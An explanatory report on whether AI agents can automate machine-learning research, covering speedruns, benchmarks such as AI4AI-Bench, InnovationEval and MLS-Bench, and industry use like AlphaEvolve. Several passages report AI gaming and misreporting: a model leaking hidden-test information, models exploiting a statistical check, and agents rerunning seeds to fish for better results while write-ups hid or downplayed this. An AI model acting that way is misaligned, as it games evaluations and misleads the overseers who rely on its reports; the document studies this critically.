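| Parameter Golf: train a model that fits into 16 megabytes | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12: train a small language model in a fixed time | CORE, a combined score on language tests (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| Airbench96: classify small images with 96% accuracy | Training time in seconds (lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

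Another 592 trials ran properly without improving the score, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy.

The most impressive gain, 38.7% on NanoChat, owes little to new ideas about learning. An agent noticed that the attention layers were using slow code. It gave every layer full-range attention, which allowed all 12 layers to use a faster routine, and later agents used the time saved to train on more data. The target ratio of data to model size rose from 12 to 130. The largest single jump, more than half of the total gain, came from increasing the amount of training data. By the 25th trial the score had reached 0.2241. The only later improvement in the final recipe, a small addition to the model's output layer, raised it by 0.0003.

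In Parameter Golf, the agents made more changes to the model itself but had less room for improvement. Public contestants had already lowered the score from 1.2244, OpenAI's simple baseline, to 1.0810, and the agents' further reduction was about 6% as large. Ning and colleagues describe the agents' work as combining, transferring and repairing known techniques.

Ning and colleagues also tested the effect of the shared log, using 200 trials of Parameter Golf. With the log, the specialists found 16 improvements and exceeded the evaluation time limit in 19% of trials. Without it, they found three improvements, none in the last 125 trials, and exceeded the limit in 61.5% of trials. They kept repeating a mistake they would have seen in the log, much as LLAMBO kept running out of memory. Specialisation seems less important, since a single general agent with the log found 14 improvements, though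 its final score was worse. Each arrangement ran only once.

### The optimiser speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible. A speedup from faster code counts as much as one from better learning. Recursive's system cut the record for this version from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

A newer version, described in *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), removes most of the engineering. Contestants may change only parts related to the optimiser, and the score is the number of training steps, however long each one takes. The newer version is therefore a more direct test of whether agents can improve how a model learns, although a method that needs fewer steps could still need more computation.

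Bakouch's company, Prime Intellect, ran 153 attempts at this contest with 18 language models and reported them in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). Each agent had eight graphics processors and no internet access. It started from a tuned recipe that already used Muon and needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry needs 2,600.

| Language model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Share of the gap to the human record |
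|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Prime Intellect usually launched at least three attempts per model and continued the most promising one, so these are best results rather than typical ones. The attempts also ran for different lengths of time, though Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when every model had the same number of hours or experiments. Returns fell quickly, with Fable 5 saving 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over roughly the next week.

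The scores are more reliable than those from autoresearch. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand claims. Prime Intellect added rules like these because models in earlier experiments had exploited the statistical test.

Almost all the models found similar ideas, so they differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run or blamed an idea for a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with three seeds. When the recipe changed, they retried failed ideas that might now help and removed parts that no longer did. Some discovered that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different results each time, because graphics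 processors are not fully deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so they could detect small improvements with fewer runs by comparing two recipes on one seed.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes included limits on the size of weights and updates, learning rates that stay high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training, all of which resemble published techniques. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of new methods and can't tell whether it reflects the models' abilities or the design of the contest.

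Results on similar tasks can be much weaker. Prime Intellect mentions a benchmark from another company, Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days on the ordinary speedrun and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

### AIDE², an agent that rewrites a research agent

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, improves the code of a research agent, whereas the agents above improved a model separate from themselves. In the inner loop, the research agent works on a varied set of AI research tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness to make it more efficient at research and keeps the rewrites that do better under a fixed evaluation budget. The underlying language models stay the same.

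Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) describes a system that, within eight days, produced a harness that beat one experts had tuned by hand for two years. This suggests that automated design works for harnesses as well as training code.

Self-improvement would be much more powerful if improved agents were also better at improving agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a test in which one of the discovered agents took over the outer loop. It continued to find improvements, but the researchers could not clearly distinguish its performance from that of the strong agent they had started with. Results from both loops are noisy, and repeating the experiment enough times to tell the agents apart would have been too expensive. The test therefore did not establish the compounding gains that some theoretical arguments predict.

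### How the gains compare with Muon

The Muon optimizer is a useful comparison for these results because people invented it while working on the same speedrun. In October 2024 it cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Karpathy's agent needed 20 changes to achieve its 11% improvement, an average of about 0.6% each, and Recursive's 2.2-second improvement was 2.8%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. A run still took half an hour when Muon appeared, but dozens of later records had removed most of the waste before Recursive's system started. The optimiser speedrun gives a fairer comparison because the agents' results and the human record have the same baseline. Fable 5 reduced the number of steps by 17%, compared with 21% for people.

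By that measure, the best agent is close to the human contestants. But Fable 5's total comes from many adjustments suited to one another and to one particular recipe, while Muon is a single idea that other developers could use in much larger models. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun would scale or that developers would use them in real training. Karpathy expects frontier laboratories to deal with this by letting swarms of agents tune small models and testing the best ideas on increasingly large ones, as in the Ladder of Scales.

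### What kinds of change the agents made

The table sorts the main accepted changes by what they alter.

| Experiment | Tuning | Engineering | Architecture | Loss or update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch run | AdamW's constants | – | Multiplier in attention | – |
| Recursive, autoresearch task | Weight-decay schedules | Compiler settings | Short-context memory, attention | Extra loss terms, optimiser changes |
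| Ning and colleagues, Parameter Golf | Compression settings | Saving space in the model file | Scaling and gating inside the layers | Extra loss term when the model adapts during evaluation |
| Ning and colleagues, NanoChat | More training data | Faster attention routine | Full-range attention, output layer | – |
| Ning and colleagues, Airbench96 | Shorter training, higher learning rate, faster warm-up | Skipping unneeded accuracy checks | – | – |
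| Prime Intellect, optimiser speedrun | Learning rate high for longer | – | – | Limits on weights and updates, weight averaging |

Agents do more than tune hyperparameters, but changes to the loss or update rule are less common than other kinds and are most prominent in the contest that allowed few other changes. When a task rewards any kind of improvement, faster code and more training data are often easier to find than a better learning algorithm.

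The keep-or-discard rule also makes larger changes harder to adopt, because they often need several edits before they help. In the comparison described earlier, Muon worked best at a lower learning rate than AdamW. If an agent replaced AdamW with Muon without lowering the learning rate, the score might get worse, and an agent following the rule strictly would discard Muon after one run. Better agents can partly avoid this problem. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

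Long searches on one metric can show that agents find real improvements without supervision, provided that the gains hold up in repeated runs. They give less evidence about whether agents can invent new ideas. The agents in Prime Intellect's experiment had no internet access, but their language models had learned from a large body of published research, so a good idea could have been recalled or newly discovered. Telling the two apart requires a task whose best known solution the model has never seen.

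## Controlled tests of whether agents can invent learning algorithms

When an agent improves a training program in an open-ended search such as autoresearch, the gain may come from better settings, faster code, a lucky random seed or a published method from the language model's training data. In 2026 several groups built tests that rule out some of these explanations and so give better evidence about whether agents can design a learning algorithm.

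### What the tests control

An autoresearch agent sees its score after every run, so a long search can fit the code to the evaluation data. In a controlled test, the agent develops its algorithm using a proxy that takes little compute, and the final score is then computed on data or with an evaluator that the agent can't query.

The evaluator has to be well protected against cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

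The second control is an equal budget for the original method, since otherwise an agent could win just by training for longer.

It is harder to make sure that the agent doesn't already know the best solution, which has to be newer than the model's training data or still unpublished. Researchers also need to separate changes to the learning rule from tuning, either by locking the settings or by reading the agent's code afterwards. No single test does all of this well. AI4AI-Bench handles budgets well and separates rule changes from tuning, while Epoch AI's InnovationEval is good at testing agents on problems whose answers they haven't seen.

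### How AI4AI-Bench works

Chi and colleagues started from ten research repositories, each with its own training algorithm, starting model and metric. Eight of the algorithms train a model using methods such as supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The other two modify models without training them. One averages 72 image classifiers into one, and the other prunes a language model by deleting about 70% of its weights.

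An agent gets four hours on one graphics processor to read the code, change it and run experiments, and it can check a fast proxy metric any number of times. Only the source code carries over afterward, so the agent can't submit a model it has already trained. The code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours. A fixed evaluator scores the last three saved versions of the model and keeps the best result. The repository's original algorithm goes through the same procedure.

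The final score is better hidden from the agent in some tasks than in others. In one task, a small model learns from a larger one. The agent can measure progress on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but the final score comes from AIME, a mathematics competition. In another task, the agent trains a model to judge which of two answers is better. The agent can see 512 of the 2,985 answer pairs used in the final evaluation, so it has some room to fit the model to the test.

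### The scoring formula

The ten metrics include accuracies, a perplexity and an automatic rating of how attractive pictures are, and averaging them directly would make no sense. Chi and colleagues therefore convert every result to a score between 0 and 1. A model that carries no information about the task scores 0, the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value that the metric allows scores 1. For a result x that beats the original algorithm's result b, the score is

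σ = 0.1 + 0.9 · (φ(x) − φ(b)) / (φ(x⋆) − φ(b))

where x⋆ is the best possible value. For most tasks φ(x) is simply x. For perplexity it is −log x, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss and only its logarithm is comparable with the losses in other tasks.

The pruning task is an example of this conversion. The original algorithm leaves the language model with a perplexity of 53.4, one submission lowered it to 16.2, and the best possible value is 1.

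- The original is log 53.4 = 3.98 away from the optimum, since log 1 = 0.
- The submission is log 16.2 = 2.79 away, so it removed 3.98 − 2.79 = 1.19.
- That is 1.19 / 3.98 = 30% of the distance.
- The score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

Without the logarithm, the submission would seem to have covered 71% of the distance.

The original code scores 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attempt can lower the score by at most 0.1 but raise it by up to 0.9. If nine attempts scored 0 and a tenth scored 1, the average would be 0.1, the same as if the code had been left unchanged all ten times. An average above 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that a typical attempt helped.

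### Results on the ten tasks

Chi and colleagues tested six language models, most at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent produced a worse model than the original code does, or no usable model. Some of these results are so close to the original code's that the difference could be chance, since each configuration tried each task only once.

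The table gives the best of the 29 results on every task.

| Task | Original algorithm | Best result | Top of the scale | Score of best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (programs that pass all tests) | 12.7% | 13.8% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning (puzzles solved) | 17.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Learning from a larger model (AIME) | 43.6% | 44.9% | 100% | 0.12 |
| Reward model (correct judgements) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 100 | 0.18 |
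| Preference optimisation (instructions followed) | 42.4% | 62.2% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning for pictures (aesthetic rating) | 5.84 | 17.7 | 23.23 | 0.71 |
| Unlearning (balanced score) | 0.887 | 1.03 | 2.08 | 0.21 |
| Generating molecules (loss, lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Averaging classifiers (accuracy) | 68.6% | 70.1% | 100% | 0.14 |
| Pruning (perplexity, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 1 | 0.42 |

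On every task at least one configuration beat the original, though the best of 29 attempts will usually include some luck.

The scale probably understates progress on most of these tasks, because no algorithm could reach the top. A perplexity of 1 would require the pruned model to predict every word of its test text with certainty. If the model had a perplexity of 11 before pruning, an algorithm that undid all the damage would score only 0.46, so the best submission, at 0.42, would be near the practical limit despite being less than halfway up the scale. Similarly, an average of 72 imperfect classifiers is very unlikely to label all 10,000 test pictures correctly.

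On the scale Chi and colleagues use, even the best system covers less than a fifth of the distance to the optimum, but this doesn't show how close the agents are to the best achievable algorithm. The benchmark also includes no human attempts, so nobody knows what an expert would score after the same four hours. The number of attempts that did worse than the original code is more informative because it doesn't depend on where the scale ends.

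Some of the large gains are less impressive than they look. On the pruning task, 27 of the 28 configurations that returned a model beat the original. But the budgets were not really equal, because the original algorithm does no training, while a submission could use up to 12 hours of it. One of the best submissions pruned the model and then fine-tuned it to recover the lost quality, so its gain comes from extra computation as well as from a better algorithm. On the picture task, the final evaluation uses the same automatic rating that the training maximises. A rise from 5.84 to 17.7 may mean that the pictures suit the rating better, and people might not prefer them.

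The perfect score came on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agents that solved every puzzle replaced the original reinforcement learning with imitation learning. They generated puzzles, computed the best move at each step, and trained the model to copy those moves. This was a clever change of algorithm for the task, but imitation learning is an old idea, and it needs a source of correct moves, which most problems don't have. Without Sokoban, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to 0.205.

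### Most submissions left the learning procedure alone

Chi and colleagues used a separate language model to read the submitted code and classify the changes, leaving Kimi K3 out of this analysis. Of the 263 submissions with a change that the model could classify, 141 changed only how the training run was carried out, such as its length. The other 122 changed the learning procedure, some in more than one way. Of these, 87 altered the loss function, 66 introduced a new kind of supervision and 21 changed the data.

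The submissions that changed the learning procedure scored 0.226 on average, and the rest scored 0.126. Without Sokoban, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. The stronger models changed the procedure more often and might have scored higher whatever they changed, so these averages don't show that agents should change the algorithm more often.

Raising reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure from 8% to 64%, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196. Among the GPT-5.6 models, which include the lowest level, the typical agent also went from running 4 evaluations to 16 and from editing 18 lines to 246. Part of the higher score comes from agents completing the task more often. Of the 19 attempts that scored zero, 12 were at the two lowest levels of effort, and all 19 failed because the agent left no working code or the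 code produced no usable model.

The 141 submissions show what agents chose to do, which may differ from what they can do. An agent with four hours to raise a score may sensibly prefer a safe adjustment to a risky new loss function. Still, the agents were instructed to improve the training algorithm, and they changed settings more often than the algorithm itself.

The most inventive agents built measuring tools before they changed anything. On the averaging task, one agent kept all 72 classifiers in the processor's memory, which cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It then compared five ways of combining them. A greedy method, which adds one classifier at a time, reached 70.25% in the agent's own measurements, practically the same as the 70.20% from weights learned by gradient descent. On the pruning task, an agent got an absurdly high perplexity of 572 and traced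 it to a bug that made the program prune the first layer with data from the last. This is careful research, but the resulting methods combine familiar ones, and nothing in AI4AI-Bench prevents an agent from using a method it remembers.

### InnovationEval and the method it withheld

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, designed InnovationEval to prevent agents from recalling a solution they had already seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), and tested two models whose training data ended before the SDPO paper appeared. The agents had no internet access. Their task was to beat a strong existing baseline with a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

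SDPO addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced by ScienceToStartup, current methods learn from a single score per attempt, although many environments also provide text that explains why an attempt failed. If a program of 300 tokens crashes, the usual methods know only that the whole program was bad. SDPO uses the error message to work out which tokens were at fault:

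1. The model writes a program, and the environment runs it and returns an error message, such as "index out of range".
2. The same model reads the message and recalculates how likely it would be to write each token of its program.
3. Training moves the model's original probabilities, without the message, towards the new ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave a probability of 0.7 to the comparison sign that made a loop run one step too far, but only 0.1 after reading the error message. Training sharply lowers that token's probability and leaves most other tokens' probabilities nearly unchanged. The model acts as its own teacher, and the error message is the teacher's only extra information. The idea takes a few sentences to explain and needs no exotic mathematics, so it is a reasonable target for an agent.

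GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, far more than the four hours plus one final run in AI4AI-Bench. Neither invented a method comparable to SDPO. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it also slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and excluded gains from outside the permitted scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

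Even Sol's small gain was apparently not an invention, since the method seems to copy earlier techniques that the agent had access to.

This is the most direct evidence so far that agents can't yet invent a good learning algorithm on request, but it covers only one method and two models. The comparison is also harsh, because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had already succeeded, and most human teams who used 3,000 GPU-hours to look for a new training technique would not find one as good. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and amount of compute. The agents fell far short of a good published result, but the test doesn't measure how they compare with an ordinary research project.

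### Overstated write-ups

Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best outcomes. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though the method has not improved.

The agents' reasoning shows they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

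Karpathy's agent also kept changes to the random seed, but anyone could see them in the list of accepted edits. A misleading write-up is harder to catch, because a reader who trusts it would believe the agent had found a new technique. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which they point out makes handing research to an agent less useful. It also increases the need for oversight, since reading an agent's account of its work is not enough.

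### Models that already knew the method

New models were released before Epoch AI had finished its analysis. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so runs with these models could still test whether an agent could implement the idea, but not whether it could come up with it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't name SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched for the term in the code it started from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Its final submission presented one substantial change as the main novelty, but that change contributed little to the score. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original paper's score.

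In these failures, the models had the idea but lost much of its benefit in the execution. This is informative because much of the discussion of automated research concerns whether AI can have new ideas. Fable 5.1's case resembles that of weaker models in the optimiser speedrun, which dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run. An agent that rejects an idea because its first implementation failed will miss good algorithms, even if it thinks of many.

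The episode also shows that this kind of test is short-lived. A method remains unseen for only one generation of models, so Epoch AI needs a new paper each time it repeats the experiment, and scores on different papers won't be strictly comparable.

### MLS-Bench and tests of transfer

InnovationEval studies one problem in depth, while *MLS-Bench* covers 140. Running all its tasks once takes about 705 GPU-hours, an average of five per task. Chi and colleagues sorted changes after the fact, but MLS-Bench prevents most tuning in advance. An agent can edit only the component under study, such as a loss function. It can't change shared settings like batch size or training length, and the evaluator rejects models with too many parameters. The editable region is just broad enough to express every established method for the problem. MLS-Bench checked this by rebuilding those methods within the region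 and reproducing their published results.

These restrictions make it clear where a gain comes from, but they also exclude some inventions. For example, the tests would miss the value of a new optimiser that worked only with a different batch size.

The agent sees the full code of at least three strong human methods, usually including the best one the researchers could reproduce, so it is unlikely to win by recalling a known method. The worst of these baselines scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, so a score above 0.5 means the agent beat the best human method in the test. This scale is easier to interpret than the one in AI4AI-Bench, where the top score represents a perfect result.

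MLS-Bench also tests transfer, which neither of the other two does systematically. It tests every method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and takes the geometric mean of the scores. This penalizes failure in one setting more heavily than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33. To keep costs down, MLS-Bench shrinks some tasks, but only as far as known methods keep their published ranking. That is a sensible check on a proxy task, though a new method could still behave differently at full size.

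The agents were far from reliably beating the human methods. They were better at tuning than at inventing, and more attempts, computing power or background information did not solve this problem. Human experts who read the submissions found that genuinely new mechanisms were rare and often poorly justified. The researchers blame weak scientific judgement as much as a lack of ideas, since the agents struggled to plan experiments and interpret the results. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the models that attempted all 140 tasks, and both are now several releases old.

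DiscoBench is another set of algorithm-discovery tasks designed to test transfer. An agent develops an algorithm on one group of datasets, and the benchmark scores that algorithm on others.

Later tests produced results similar to those of MLS-Bench. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026, five models fell short of the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges. The models had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and metrics.

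All of these benchmarks use training runs far smaller than commercial ones. OpenRSI, a project led by groups at MIT-IBM and Amazon, has previewed a test that would at least show whether an optimiser's advantage shrinks steadily as models grow, as Lion's did on language models. An agent would design the optimiser, and the evaluation would measure its advantage on six models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Training the smallest takes 18 GPU-hours and the largest 2,932, which explains why few groups have tried such a test. The project has not yet published results.

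### Asking the authors of unpublished papers

All these tests need a metric that a program can compute. Much research has no such metric, because part of the work is deciding what to measure. Researchers sometimes submit AI-written papers to peer review instead, but reviewers are overloaded and their verdicts vary a lot.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, use another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that hasn't been published yet, and its authors grade the agent's answer. The paper's findings can't be in the model's training data, and the graders know the question better than any reviewer could.

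In the July 2026 study, agents worked on two such questions. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

Two questions are a very small sample, and an author who has settled on one approach may judge another too harshly. Still, the result is consistent with the other tests. In InnovationEval, the agents ran long series of experiments without finding a useful method, and in MLS-Bench they found tuning easier than invention. Writing and running code seems to be a smaller obstacle than inventing a method, except when an agent has to reproduce someone else's delicate method, as with SDPO.

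### How quickly these results go out of date

AI4AI-Bench tested models that were current in August 2026, and newer ones were available by October. Whether its conclusions still hold depends on which abilities are improving.

Engineering ability has improved a lot between model generations. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached after eight, so they were 1.8 times faster. Opus 4.6, one of the models in MLS-Bench's main evaluation, is thus already far behind, at least on a task with a clear measure of success.

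The kind of work agents do also shows signs of changing. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents competed to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly minor changes, and all their runs shortened the training schedule from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable introduced new ideas. In this contest, the finding that agents mainly tune no longer held after one model generation, though a new idea in a speedrun can be much smaller than a new learning algorithm.

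METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), compares tasks that have a clear measure of success with tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the findings. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months. The new measurements include much longer tasks and still show exponential growth in some abilities. If the four-month doubling applied to the design of learning algorithms, the length of task that models can complete in that area would already have doubled since the AI4AI-Bench results.

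It may not apply. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, which is closer to inventing a method than to fixing a program. METR's researchers judged the designs and found none of them useful. But METR now rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This evidence suggests that the ability to do open-ended research is improving from a low level, so a verdict from the summer of 2026 could be wrong by the summer of 2027.

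People disagree about how far the rapid trend applies to real research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in a separate assessment of Anthropic, estimated the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate. By contrast, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's internal data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks without a clear measure of success.

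## What AI developers use in practice and report about it

The companies that train the largest models have unreleased models and far more computing power than agents get in any benchmark, so their practice could be well ahead of what the benchmarks show. Their publications report automated design in a few parts of large training runs, mainly low-level code and small formulas inside the model. Optimisers and loss functions are still mostly designed by people.

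### Optimisers in large training runs

AdamW remains the dominant optimiser for large language models, according to Ranganath. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter designed it in 2017 to correct how Adam handled weight decay. Its main rival, Muon, is also a human design. Keller Jordan developed it with several collaborators in 2024 while working on the NanoGPT speedrun.

Muon treats the running average of a weight matrix's gradient as a set of directions, each with its own strength (a singular value). A few strong directions usually dominate, so Muon makes the strengths roughly equal before applying the update. Doing this exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then passes it five times through a formula that changes each strength s to

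3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If one direction starts at 1 and another at 0.1, they end at 0.70 and 0.71, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. Jordan found the three constants with an improvised gradient-based search, which automatically tuned a rule that people had designed.

Muon needed more human work before it could train very large models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, added weight decay and rescaled the updates. While preparing Kimi K2, its engineers found that some attention scores, which determine how strongly one token draws on another, grew beyond 1,000 and could make training unstable. They added a rule that shrinks the weights that produce the scores whenever a score exceeds 100, and the loss then showed no sudden jumps during training on 15.5 trillion tokens. The problem had appeared in a test model that used 9 billion parameters for each token, so a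 search that tested only small models might never have revealed it.

Lion is the only optimiser found by automated search whose use in large training runs has been publicly reported. Chen and colleagues reported that Google used it in production to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. In 2023 MosaicML, a start-up now part of Databricks, used Lion to pretrain language models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

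The table compares the larger of these with later open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The figures come from the developers' technical reports and model cards. The last column is the number of parameters used for each token times the number of training tokens, a rough measure of computation.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Optimiser | Computation relative to MPT-30B |
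|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B (MosaicML, 2023) | 30 billion | 1 trillion | Lion | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | AdamW | 211 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | AdamW | 18 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | Muon, with the added rule | 17 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI, 2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | Muon | 25 |

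A discovered optimiser has therefore trained a useful language model from start to finish, and that model is four times the size of the largest language model in Lion's published tests. But all the bigger runs in the table used human-designed optimisers, as did the newer GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, which were trained with Muon. This is consistent with Lion's advantage shrinking as language models grew. No developer has publicly reported training a large language model with a learned optimiser such as VeLO or Celo2.

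### Other parts of the training recipe

Two small formulas from automated searches have gone further than Lion. Both are activation functions, which a network applies to individual numbers between its matrix multiplications. The traditional choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google searched for alternatives by training small image networks, and the best result was

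f(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

This function, which they named Swish, resembles ReLU but bends smoothly. It turns 3 into 2.86 and −1 into −0.27. Other researchers had already designed the same formula by hand, so the search partly rediscovered it. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, also at Google, combined Swish with a gate, a second set of numbers that multiplies Swish's output. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all use this combination, called SwiGLU.

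The other formula squares ReLU's output. A Google team found it in 2021 with an evolutionary search over the code of small transformers. Nvidia later used it in Nemotron-4 340B, which trained on 9 trillion tokens with about half as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B. This is a stronger case of transfer than Lion. One reason may be that an activation function stores nothing from one training step to the next, so it can fail in fewer ways over a long run.

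The rest of the recipe looks much more human:

| Component | Common choice in large open-weight models | Who or what designed it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, often with many "expert" subnetworks of which each token uses a few | People |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | People, partly from a search result |
| Pretraining loss | −log p of the next token, sometimes of later tokens too | People |
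| Reinforcement-learning loss | GRPO and related methods | People |
| Schedule | Warm-up, then a constant or slowly falling learning rate, then decay | People, with numbers tuned in small runs |
| Training data | Filtered web pages, books, code and model-written text | People, with trained models as filters |

DeepSeek introduced GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. If one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The right answer then gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before a final rescaling. None of the technical reports used for the table of optimisers mentions a loss found by automated search, such as DiscoPOP.

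Data selection is harder to classify. For Llama 3, Meta wrote a description of good documents, had Llama 2 judge a sample against it, and trained smaller models on those judgements so that they could assess the full collection. Meta also compared data mixtures in small training runs. Trained models decided which pages to keep, but people set the standard and chose among the mixtures.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

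The clearest production use of automated design is in code that affects how fast a model trains but not what it learns. Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve (2025) describes several examples from Google's own systems.

Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, uses a short function that AlphaEvolve evolved. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and new jobs then can't use those processors. The function scores how well each job fits each machine, based on the processors and memory that the job needs and the machine has free. Google tested it in a simulator built from past workloads, then put it into production, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The engineers chose it over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning partly because it is readable and easier to debug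 and predict.

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main language model. The kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the best tile sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing tile sizes on half of the recorded shapes and tested it on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup removes about 19% of the kernel's running time, so the 1% total saving implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time.

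AlphaEvolve edited low-level FlashAttention code that a compiler had already optimised, and made the kernel 32% faster for the configuration that mattered to Google. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU chip, a change that Google's chip designers checked. Standard design tools independently found the same saving later in the process, so AlphaEvolve found it earlier but did not improve the final result.

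Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Automating AI Research* that Meta also uses language models to generate optimised kernels for its own infrastructure. He points out that kernels suit automation unusually well because a program can easily check the result. It can compare a new kernel's output with the old one's and time both within seconds, whereas a new update rule has to keep working over weeks of training. AlphaEvolve's savings are therefore good evidence of what automated design can do for engineering, but weak evidence of its prospects for learning algorithms.

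### AI's share of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI

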